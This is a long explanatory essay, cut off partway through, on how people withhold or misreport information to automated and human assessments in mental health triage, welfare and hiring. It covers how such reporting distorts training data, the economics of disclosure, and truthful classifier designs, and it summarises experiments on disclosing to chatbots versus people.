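# Hiding information from automated assessment, and the damage to training data

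## What does it mean to hide information from an automated assessment?

An automated assessment is a system that turns information about a person into a score or category that someone uses to make a decision about them. Health services use such systems to sort patients by urgency, welfare agencies to identify eligible households, and employers to shortlist applicants. Some of the information comes from existing records, but much of it comes from the people being assessed, who fill in questionnaires, answer chatbots and describe their homes or working habits. They usually have some idea which answers will help or hurt them.

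Strategic reporting means choosing what to report based on the consequences one expects. It can lead to a wrong decision about the person reporting. Its effects can also outlast that decision, because organisations keep the answers and may use them to build the next assessment. Much of the evidence concerns doctors, home visitors and simple scoring rules, and some of it may not apply to AI systems.

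### From one answer to the next model

*Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation* (Yamada, Ishitsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese university that asks its undergraduates to complete a mental health survey each year. The survey includes the Kessler scale, which has ten questions about distress in the past month, each scored from 0 (none of the time) to 4 (all of the time). For example, a student's honest answer to the question about feeling worthless might be 3.

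The university adds up the ten answers without using AI, and the counselling service contacts the student if the total is 15 or more out of 40. The 15 is a threshold, the score at which a person is treated differently. If the student's honest total is 15, marking one answer 2 instead of 3 lowers it to 14, and the service doesn't contact them.

Students who do visit the service fill in an intake form that asks whether they currently have suicidal thoughts, and the service stores their yes-or-no answer. Yamada and colleagues used these records to build a model that predicts the intake answer from the earlier survey. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues, 2021) explains the usual terms. A feature is a piece of information about a person that a model uses as input, and a label is the recorded outcome that the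 model learns to predict. Training data consists of the features and labels for many people. Here it came from 1,136 students who first visited between 2017 and 2019. The model was a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

The formula counts the worthlessness answer as either high (3 or 4) or low (0 to 2). A high answer multiplies the odds of suicidal thoughts at intake by about 2.04. Suppose the formula gives the honest student a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If the student answers 2 instead of 3, the odds fall to about 0.12 and the probability to about 11%. Yamada and colleagues chose a reference threshold of about 13%, so a one-point change on one question would take this student from flagged to unflagged.

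At that threshold the model flagged about 70% of the students who reported suicidal thoughts at intake. This share of true cases flagged is called the detection rate. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also flags more people who are in no danger. Boudreaux and colleagues describe an American model built from nearly 20 million health visits, with answers to a depression questionnaire among its features. Visits in the top 5% of risk scores preceded 43% of the suicides, and visits in the top 25% preceded 80%.

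In the Japanese data, though, a "true case" is a student who said yes on the intake form. A student who hides suicidal thoughts on that form is recorded in the training data as a healthy case, and a low risk score for that student then counts as a correct prediction. Of the 1,584 students whose survey totals crossed the threshold of 15 in those years, 735 came in for an interview and 849 did not respond to the service. The university has features for those 849 but no labels, so the model could not learn from them. Some may have been avoiding the service, and others may have been busy. If the most distressed students were the most likely to stay away, the labels are missing not at random, meaning that whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been.

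Yamada and colleagues want further tests before anyone uses their model routinely, but elsewhere AI already does part of this work. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Limbic Access, a chatbot through which patients refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies in England. (Some of these researchers work for the company that makes it.) The chatbot collects questionnaire scores, flags those above a clinical threshold, and uses machine learning to infer the patient's most likely problem and choose further questions. An early answer can therefore change which questions the patient sees next, as well as the score. The chatbot then adds a report, including a risk level, to the patient's health record before a clinician assesses the patient. If a patient indicates suicidal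 intent, it provides details of emergency services and sends the clinic a crisis alert.

*AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (Smith, Hamer-Hunt and colleagues, 2026) discusses CHRONOSIG, a British project whose software learns associations between patients' stored psychiatric records and the triage decisions that clinical teams made about them. Those past decisions serve as the labels, so if a patient's answer misled the team, the software can learn the team's mistake as though it were correct. One member of a 16-person focus group of patients and carers distrusted AI because of "garbage in, garbage out".

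### Four forms of strategic reporting

People can keep information from an assessment in four ways. The examples in the table are invented, to fix the meaning of each term.

| Form | Mental health triage | Welfare | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omission**: leaving a question blank, or not mentioning something true | A patient tells a chatbot about poor sleep and leaves out self-harm | A claimant leaves the box for a lodger's rent empty | An applicant leaves a short, unhappy job off the form |
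| **False answer**: giving an untrue value | A patient with frequent thoughts of death marks "not at all" | A car owner reports having no car | An applicant claims a certificate he never earned |
| **Selective emphasis**: stressing some true or plausible traits and playing down others | A patient dwells on pressure at work and passes quickly over drinking | A claimant describes the worst days of an illness and barely mentions the better ones | An applicant stresses logic and plays down intuition |
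| **Avoidance**: staying away from a service so that no record exists | A student ignores the counselling service's call | A parent in need does not ask for help | A jobseeker skips vacancies that mention AI screening |

A blank field is visible in the data, and whether it helps the person depends on how the system treats blanks, which is the subject of formal models of omission. A false answer looks like any other answer, and a person who avoids the assessment is missing from the data entirely.

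An answer can also be partly false. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, distinguish denying suicidal thoughts from admitting them but rating them too low. Their participants, all of whom had recently had suicidal thoughts, answered questions on their phones three times a day for 30 days. Under an automatic rule, a researcher tried to phone anyone who rated their active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5. No AI was involved. Of the 81 participants who recalled having such thoughts during a survey, 48 later said they had denied or under-rated them at least once.

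People can emphasize selectively without saying anything untrue. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) had people compete for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical attributes slightly higher than those who expected a person to judge it. Almost any order could pass as a fair self-description.

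LPE Project's *The Maternal Control Complex* gives an example of avoidance by a Rhode Island mother in extreme poverty, who feared asking for help "because I'm scared that it's gonna work against me". She was dealing with human officials.

### Incentives in both directions

Applicants for aid often want to look sicker, poorer or less capable than they are. In *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared what applicants to an anti-poverty programme said they owned with what officials found on home visits. The programme was Mexico's Oportunidades, according to the Wilson Center, and it assessed applicants through a questionnaire and a visitor. Blattman reports in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of* that 83% of car owners said they had no car, while 39% of those without a toilet said they had one, which could only hurt their claim.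 Martinelli and Parker attribute the underreporting to deception and the overreporting to embarrassment.

A parent filling in a depression questionnaire may have strong reasons to appear well. Hozhabrafkan, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 papers on screening during pregnancy and the first year after birth, most of it done by people or on paper, in *Women's Experiences of Screening and Assessment of Mental Health Problems*. The most serious fear they found was that child protection services would take the baby away. In *Experiences of postpartum mental health sequelae among black and biracial women*, one mother admitted answering a questionnaire dishonestly because she feared those services. The researchers thought this had probably affected her ability to get mental health support.

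People filling in the same form can have an incentive to exaggerate or to understate. Parents interviewed for *Perceived Facilitators of and Barriers to Implementation of a Decision Support Tool*, a study of depression screening for adolescents, worried that their children might exaggerate their symptoms or play them down. Because the errors can go in either direction, an analyst cannot correct such data by adding a fixed amount to every score.

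### Wrong answers with other causes

People give many wrong answers without meaning to, for example because they forget. *What leads to measurement errors* links answers in three large American household surveys to New York State's records of food stamps and cash assistance. Such a comparison can show that a person received food stamps and did not report them, but not whether the person forgot or deliberately denied it.

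People also misread questions, or find that none of the options fits. Women in the studies that Hozhabrafkan and colleagues reviewed were unsure whether to tick "yes" for symptoms that came and went. Some questionnaires asked only about the past seven days, so a woman whose symptoms were worst two weeks ago could answer truthfully and still go unnoticed.

Shame is harder to separate from strategic motives. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2026) found that people under-report their own benefits in surveys, but less so where more of the people around them also take part in the programs. These survey answers don't affect anyone's benefits, so stigma can distort reports even when nobody is being assessed. Both motives appear in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, which found that 40% to 47.5% of patients who had faced abuse,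 sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts had kept at least one of these from a clinician. Over 70% of those patients gave embarrassment as a reason, but many also wanted to avoid a difficult follow-up such as medication or therapy. Only the wish to avoid follow-up is strategic in the sense used here, and the same patient could report both reasons.

Finally, people may change what they do and report it accurately. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) reserves "gaming" for strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. An applicant who learns a skill because it raises their score has become a better candidate and misled nobody. According to the same paper, a strategic response can also correct an algorithm's error. A claimant whose car no longer runs might answer "no car" for tactical reasons and bring the score closer to the truth. Strategic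 reporting is broader than gaming because it includes both this claimant and the mother who hides her depression.

People can alter training data by actually changing their behaviour. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people played a bargaining game more fairly when they knew their play would train an AI. They didn't misreport anything, but a developer who took their play as typical would have overestimated how fair people are.

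### Intent and expectation

Researchers have to study intent indirectly, because a wrong answer does not show why someone gave it. Knorr and Ammerman asked their participants afterwards, but this relies on people admitting their dishonesty and probably misses some of those who hid the most. Martinelli and Parker found that when benefits were larger, applicants understated their possessions more and overstated them less. Forgetfulness should not depend on the size of a payment, so this pattern is good evidence of strategic misreporting across a group, though it cannot identify which applicants were lying.

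People act on the consequences they expect, which can be far from what happens. Among Knorr and Ammerman's participants who had thought about hiding or under-rating suicidal thoughts, at least half feared a visit from emergency services and about a third feared forced hospitalisation. The researchers made 78 check-ins with 33 people, and none led to either outcome. Participants had heard a detailed explanation of the procedure beforehand, although the procedure did allow for an emergency call in extreme cases. In *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, every American airline pilot interviewed believed that reporting any mental health problem could threaten their licence, whatever the regulator or the airline said.

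Actual consequences still matter, because people hear about what happened to others. Another mother in the study of Black and biracial women had a sister who reported symptoms of postpartum depression, went into hospital and had her child placed in state custody. The mother's caution does not seem irrational.

People's expectations about who or what is judging them may also affect how they behave. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a company's game-based test without being told whether a person or an algorithm would assess them. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior more, though the correlation was weak (0.12).

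### Three comparisons

Three comparisons need to stay apart when reading this evidence, and studies often change more than one thing at a time.

One distinction is between disclosing to a machine and disclosing to a human assessor. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites a study in which military service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment, but the stakes may well have differed too. In *'Next Stop: Mum'*, an evaluation of a Polish programme against postpartum depression, average depression scores were higher on an online questionnaire than on one completed beside a midwife. Neither questionnaire involved AI, and the evaluators thought anonymity was the likely reason for the difference.

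Another comparison is between an assessment with consequences and one without. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3% of 1,220 pilots did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, while 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. The examiner is human in both cases, and only the consequences differ. However, these figures measure stated intentions rather than behavior, and they come from different questions, so they are not directly comparable.

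Goergen and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of an AI assessor from the effect of being assessed at all. They asked people to rate how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.42 with no mention of assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. Comparing only the first and last groups would have made the whole difference look like an effect of the AI, but some of it also appeared with a human assessor.

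Publishing an assessment rule tells people what to aim for, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that they will game it only where they can change the relevant trait enough, and easily enough, to alter the outcome. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, summarises theoretical work in which concealing a rule can backfire because people respond to whatever rule they imagine. Goergen and colleagues saw people respond to an imagined rule in this way. When they asked participants to consider that their assumptions about the algorithm might be wrong, the extra emphasis on analytical traits disappeared, although the assessor was still an algorithm and participants had learned nothing about how it scored.

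## When does it pay to withhold information?

Someone deciding whether to tell an assessor something can weigh the likely help against the likely penalty and the shame of telling. Disclosure pays when:

chance of help × value of help > chance of penalty × cost of penalty + shame

In an invented example, a new mother with symptoms of depression values treatment at 40 points on her own scale and thinks an honest answer gives her a 50% chance of getting it, so her expected benefit is 20. She regards a child protection inquiry as a loss of 300 points and puts the chance at 5%, an expected loss of 15. Embarrassment adds 3, bringing the total to 18, so she discloses. If a friend's story then raises her estimate of an inquiry to 10%, her expected loss rises to 33 and she keeps quiet, even though the actual risk hasn't changed. Disclosure stops being worthwhile to her when her estimate reaches just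 under 6%.

A patient who is ashamed of something feels that shame when she tells a clinician, whatever happens afterwards. In the two samples in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, 66% and 53% of the patients who had withheld something said they didn't want a clinician to judge or lecture them. Some consequences are also hard to classify. A clinic may see a referral for therapy as help, while a patient who dreads therapy sees it as a penalty.

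This comparison assumes that withholding information has no consequences, but an assessor may draw conclusions from a blank. In 1981 two economists separately showed how much those conclusions can harm whoever left it.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses the number.

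The argument also works for test scores. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the assessor knows that every applicant has one. If they all stay silent, the assessor's best guess for each is 50, so everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. The silent applicants now average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only those with the very lowest scores have nothing to gain.

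*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Applicants filling in short forms can choose what to emphasise in the same way.

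Unravelling requires the assessor to know that the missing information exists. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in the model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an assessor usually can't tell, for example, whether an applicant with no test score is withholding one or never took the test.

Suppose 10% of applicants have no score to report, and their average ability is 50, like everyone else's. They raise the average of the silent group, so unravelling stops early. Applicants with scores below about 24 do better by staying silent, because the assessor values every silent applicant at about 24. If half the applicants have no score, the cut-off rises to about 41. The applicants with no score lose out, because the assessor values them below their average of 50.

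Researchers first studied this problem in company reporting. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) found that disclosure is only partial when investors can't tell whether silent managers know nothing or know something bad.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American colleges let applicants choose whether to submit scores from the SAT, a standard admissions test. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023) studied 275,920 people who applied to 50 colleges for entry in 2021, using data that included the scores applicants had withheld from the colleges. The assessors were colleges rather than AI systems.

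Applicants tended to disclose high scores and withhold low ones. The same applicant was more likely to withhold a score from a college where it was relatively low than from one where it was relatively high. Low scorers also disclosed less in areas where the pandemic had disrupted testing most. The theory predicts this because more people there had no score. The colleges' decisions tended to reward low scorers for withholding. Higher Ed Dive reports that enrolled students who had withheld their scores averaged the 19th percentile of earlier classes, while those who had disclosed them matched the median.

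People can also gain from withholding information because readers are too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An automated assessment can have a similar weakness if its developers fill each blank with the average value, because everyone below average then has a reason to leave the field empty.

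### Changing the record at a cost

People can also alter what an assessor sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who respond to those rules. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into categories, such as accept (+1) and reject (−1). In Hardt and colleagues' model, an organisation called Jury publishes a classifier *f*. A person called Contestant, whose true record is *x*, then chooses a record *y* to present. Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *c* is the cost of changing the record from *x* to *y*. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant makes the change only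 if it costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision to be correct for the true record.

If Jury knows the cost, it can raise its threshold. Suppose each extra book costs 0.04, so that parents will buy fewer than 50. A school that wants families with more than 100 books can then require 150. Families with 101 books will buy 49 more, but families with 100 will not buy the 50 they need, because those would cost exactly 2. The school now admits the families it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 more to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) raises this objection to gaming-proof rules in general, since honest people who deserve a favourable decision may face a higher bar.

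Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for a class of costs that includes the book example. They proved that, for costs in general, closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. On 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers could game only a little.

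*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) tested the same setting on a spam data set. A classifier trained without accounting for gaming was 81% accurate on unaltered records but about 54% accurate after strategic changes to the records, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method designed to account for these changes restored accuracy to about 80%. In both studies the researchers calculated how a spammer would respond, so the results show how vulnerable the classifiers are to gaming, not how much real people game them.

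### Truthful classifiers

These methods need an estimate of how much effort or money each change takes. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for this estimate by studying only omission. In its model, people can freely leave out any information but cannot alter what they report.

Their example is a college that admits students based on two tests, the SAT and its competitor, the ACT. Each score is high or low, and some applicants have taken only one test. The eight possible records are equally common. For each record, the table gives the share of applicants the college ought to accept, and it compares two rules.

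| SAT | ACT | Should be accepted | Simple rule | Best truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| High | Low | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| High | None | 60% | Accept | Accept |
| None | High | 60% | Accept | Reject |
| Low | High | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | None | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| None | Low | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Low | 10% | Reject | Reject |

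The simple rule accepts every record for which acceptance is more often right than wrong. If everyone reports honestly, it makes the wrong decision for 25% of applicants. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can get in by hiding the SAT score, which raises the error rate to 30%. The college does best by rejecting everyone who reports only a high ACT score. The error rate is then 27.5%, and nobody gains by hiding a score. But this also rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, 60% of whom deserved a place.

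Krishnaswamy and colleagues write *x* → *x′* when a person with the true record *x* can report *x′* by leaving things out. An applicant with a low SAT and a high ACT can report only the high ACT, but an applicant who took only the ACT cannot invent an SAT score. If 1 means accept and 0 means reject, the expected error of a classifier *f* is:

loss(*f*) = Pr[ *y* ≠ max *f*(*x′*) ], with the maximum over every *x′* such that *x* → *x′*

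Here *y* is the correct decision. The formula includes a maximum because each person chooses the permitted report that gives the best result, so it measures how often that result is wrong.

A classifier is truthful if a full report never leads to a worse decision than a partial one, that is, if *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x′*) whenever *x* → *x′*. The simple rule is not truthful because it rejects an applicant who reports a low SAT score and a high ACT score, but accepts the same applicant if they report only the ACT score.

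The college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. For any other classifier, it can work out which decision each person would get by withholding, and give them that decision when they report in full. The simple rule, for example, is equivalent to a truthful rule that accepts applicants who report a low SAT and a high ACT, and both have an error rate of 30%.

The problem arises only because some applicants truly lack a score. If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject any incomplete application, so everyone would disclose their scores, as in the unravelling argument.

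### Three ways to build one

Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three methods. One of them, MINCUT, treats the choice of which records to accept as a network problem. Each possible record is a point in the network, and the algorithm assigns it to the accept side or the reject side. The penalty for accepting a record is the share of people who have that record and should be rejected, and the penalty for rejecting it is the share who have it and should be accepted. An infinite penalty rules out any division that rejects *x* and accepts an *x′* that the same person could report. A standard algorithm then finds the division with the lowest total penalty. This is optimal when the college knows exactly how common each record is and how often accepting it is right. With limited data, MINCUT can fit accidental patterns, and it gives no clear answer for records unlike those in the data.

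HILL-CLIMBING combines several smaller classifiers, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. The system accepts a person if any of the classifiers does, so reporting more features can never hurt their chances. Krishnaswamy and colleagues proved that every truthful classifier can take this form. In the college example, a single classifier that accepts high SAT scores is enough. The algorithm trains the system by refitting each classifier in turn on the people all the others reject, until the total error stops falling.

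IC-LR, short for incentive-compatible logistic regression, restricts the weights in an ordinary logistic regression. It gives every feature a value of zero or more, counts a blank as zero, and resets any negative weight to zero during training, so filling in a blank can never lower a score. Features that count against a person have to be reversed. For example, a lender could replace the number of missed payments with ten minus that number, so a blank counts the same as ten missed payments.

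Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit approval records from four countries. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random to represent information that applicants didn't have. They then calculated which other values each applicant would benefit from hiding. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs with four features. An arrow marks the change in accuracy when applicants go from reporting honestly to withholding strategically. The truthful methods have one figure because withholding doesn't help anyone under them.

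| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL-CLIMBING | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| MINCUT | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| IC-LR | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary model, blanks filled with typical values | 79.6% → 79.1% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% |
| Separate ordinary model for each set of available features | 80.8% → 54.5% | 63.1% → 50.8% | 67.0% → 51.1% | 66.5% → 59.0% |

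HILL-CLIMBING was the most consistent of the truthful methods. MINCUT did no better than guessing in Poland, nor did IC-LR in Taiwan, but both improved greatly once the researchers grouped the values into bands. Filling in blanks with typical values worked well in Australia and Poland because those values happened to count against the applicant, so people generally had little reason to hide anything.

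The contrast grew when the researchers used all the features and grouped the values. In Poland, the ordinary model with filled-in blanks was 78.3% accurate under honest reporting and 50.3% accurate under strategic withholding. IC-LR was 77.3% accurate in both cases. Protection against withholding therefore lowered accuracy by one percentage point when everyone was honest and raised it by 27 points when applicants withheld strategically. The withholding figures assume that every applicant finds the best set of values to hide, which real applicants may not manage.

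### Where the assumptions fail

"Truthful" has a narrow meaning in this model because people can leave blanks but cannot lie. If they could report anything with no disadvantage and no risk of detection, they could change any record into any other. The condition *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x′*) would then have to hold in both directions for every pair of records, so the only truthful classifier would give everyone the same decision. A rule can reward honest answers only if the assessor can check them or if lying has some disadvantage.

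This is a serious problem in mental health triage, because nobody else can directly check whether a person has suicidal thoughts. A clinic could treat a blank answer as a warning sign, but a patient who wants to avoid a call could then deny or understate the thoughts, as many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants did. Welfare officials can check some answers against records or by visiting the home, although applicants to Mexico's Oportunidades still gave false answers. The model fits hiring best where applicants choose which certificates or test scores to submit. It fits less well when they describe their own personalities, as in Goergen and colleagues' experiments, because they can emphasize some traits over others instead of leaving blanks.

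The model also assumes that everyone wants the same decision. This is reasonable for jobs and cash benefits, but one patient may want a clinic to flag them while another fears it. If the system can't tell these patients apart, a rule that gives neither a reason to withhold must make the same decision about a full record and any partial version of it. Since anyone can leave everything blank, the rule must again treat everyone alike.

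Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that people know the rule. Job applicants often have to guess it, and people may not believe the official account of it, as the American pilots' fears for their licences showed. Welfare applicants may know that possessions matter without knowing how much each one counts, and researchers in Kenya have tested how such partial knowledge changes behaviour.

A truthful classifier has the advantage that people can respond well to it without knowing its details, as long as they believe that a full report can't hurt them. Those who don't believe this may still withhold information and get a worse decision. Most colleges in the SAT study said that a missing score would not count against anyone, but applicants' choices varied with how each college worded its policy.

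Keeping a rule secret is an unreliable alternative. Hardt and colleagues note that rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the extra prediction error that secrecy causes the "price of opacity", and identifies conditions under which an organisation would predict better by publishing its rule.

Even people who know a rule may not respond to it as the model predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the standard assumption that people are perfectly rational. Shame can also lead people to withhold information, because a truthful classifier guarantees only that disclosure won't worsen the decision. Someone who expects the same decision either way still has a reason to hide an embarrassing fact, such as not having a toilet in the Mexican case.

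The methods also need honest training records, an assumption that Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave for future work to relax. The Japanese university could not be sure that its intake answers were honest. Welfare agencies that train a model on unchecked applications, and employers that train one on past applicants' self-descriptions, would have the same problem.

Finally, the model includes only people who take part. *Classification under Strategic Self-Selection* studies people who decide whether to apply, which is closer to the situation of the Rhode Island mother who was afraid to ask for help. Among those who do take part, a truthful classifier can disadvantage people with little to report, such as an immigrant with no credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because if the classifier accepted empty records, anyone could get in by submitting one.

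## Do people tell a machine less than they tell a person?

Models of strategic classification treat an assessor as a rule, regardless of whether a person or a program applies it. In experiments, that difference often affects how much people disclose, though not always in the same direction. American service members admitted more symptoms of trauma to an animated interviewer than on a form, while people describing a headache or flu wrote less when they expected a chatbot to read their description. People playing for money lied more to machines than to other people, but not when they knew exactly how the machine would check them.

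Answering a machine rather than a person may change how ashamed people feel without changing what they think will happen to them, and this explains much of the pattern. None of these experiments used a machine to decide anything about a participant's care, benefits or job.

### Soldiers and a virtual interviewer

After a deployment, American service members fill in the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which becomes part of their military health record. Three of its yes-or-no questions cover the core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) also asked National Guard members back from Afghanistan these questions on an anonymous computer version of the form and in a spoken interview with a virtual human, an animated character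 that ran automatically.

The interview began with small talk, and the three questions came up as part of a longer conversation. The character nodded, asked follow-up questions and responded to bad news with phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Participants sat alone, and the researchers told them that nobody would watch and that the recordings would stay within the research team. Two coders later classified each spoken answer as yes or no.

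Of the 29 volunteers, 24 completed all three versions. Out of three symptoms, they reported an average of 0.25 on the official form (6 yes answers in total), 0.33 on the anonymous form (8) and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer (19). The difference between the interviewer and each form was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the difference between the two forms was not significant.

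Anonymity appeared to add two admissions, and the interviewer another eleven. But 24 people are too few to show that anonymity hardly matters, and in a much larger military comparison cited by Lucas and colleagues, people reported two to four times as many symptoms on anonymous forms. The wording and order of the questions may also explain the eleven extra admissions. The question on the official form is about an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it caused symptoms in the past month, whereas the interviewer asked about "any bad dreams", which is easier to say yes to. Everyone had also filled in the anonymous form before the interview, so they had had time to think about the questions.

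Lucas and colleagues removed the difference in wording in a second study, which had no official form and involved 132 serving and former members of the military. The 126 who completed both versions reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the format had no effect). Among the half who had scored lower on a separate PTSD questionnaire, the average rose from 0.17 on the form to 0.53 with the interviewer, while the other half's average barely changed.

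The researchers think a virtual interviewer might detect people who conceal symptoms on questionnaires. It might also prompt people to mention ordinary bad dreams that they wouldn't count as a symptom on a form. No clinician examined the participants, so the study can't show which reports were more accurate.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the extra reports to rapport, the feeling of connection that a form lacks. Neither study had a human interviewer, so the studies don't show whether soldiers would have told a person more or less. Lucas and colleagues do cite a 2014 experiment in which everyone talked to a virtual human. People disclosed more personal details when they thought it ran automatically than when they thought a person in another room was operating it.

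Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports the opposite result from a different experiment. Participants shared more about themselves, and felt better supported, when the researchers led them to believe that a chatbot was a person. Perhaps people in a clinical interview imagine a hidden operator as a stranger who might be judging them, while people in a chat imagine someone who might be sympathetic.

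### Less detail for chatbots

Patients may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor, even when they have nothing embarrassing to report. In *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (University of Würzburg, 2026), Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues had 500 people write simulated reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports.

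Symptom reports averaged 228.7 characters for the supposed chatbot and 255.6 for the supposed doctor. The difference is about a tenth, long enough to include a detail such as "worse when I lie down flat". More importantly, the chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging how urgently someone needed care. The effect appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

Few people are ashamed of having flu, and these participants had nothing to lose by describing it. The researchers suggest that people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular to their case, a belief called uniqueness neglect. They also mention that people may doubt the software's diagnostic ability or worry about privacy. Reis says that people may withhold information unconsciously. Some of the missing detail may therefore be due to low effort rather than strategy, although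 a triage system would receive the same incomplete description either way.

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) studied a more sensitive subject, mental health. They asked 373 people to imagine a consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Every group read the same conversation, but it took place face to face with a doctor, with a doctor through a computer, or with a chatbot. Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information.

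Average willingness was 4.78 with the doctor face to face, 4.23 with the doctor online and 3.85 with the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the face-to-face doctor was 0.59 standard deviations and was statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers often call a gap of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor was 0.22 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

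The results support the abstract's claim that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but only for a human in the same room. The online doctor's advantage over the chatbot was less than half as large as the face-to-face doctor's. The comparison between the chatbot and the online doctor was also weak, because many participants seem to have doubted that the doctor was human. On a seven-point scale, the online doctor group's average rating for the statement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

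Alsaad and colleagues expected a chatbot to make people feel less inhibited, but found no significant difference in inhibition between the three groups. Participants only said what they would disclose, which may differ from what people type to a chatbot when they are unwell and want help.

### Lying for money

Economists have studied false answers by paying people according to what they report. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), 468 people from a Zurich university participant pool tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and reported the results. Each winning toss they reported earned them 2 Swiss francs (about $2). Nobody else saw the tosses, so nobody could prove that a participant had lied, and lying carried no penalty.

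Honest reports would show wins on about half the tosses. If people report a share *m* of their losing tosses as wins, the total share of reported wins is:

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1

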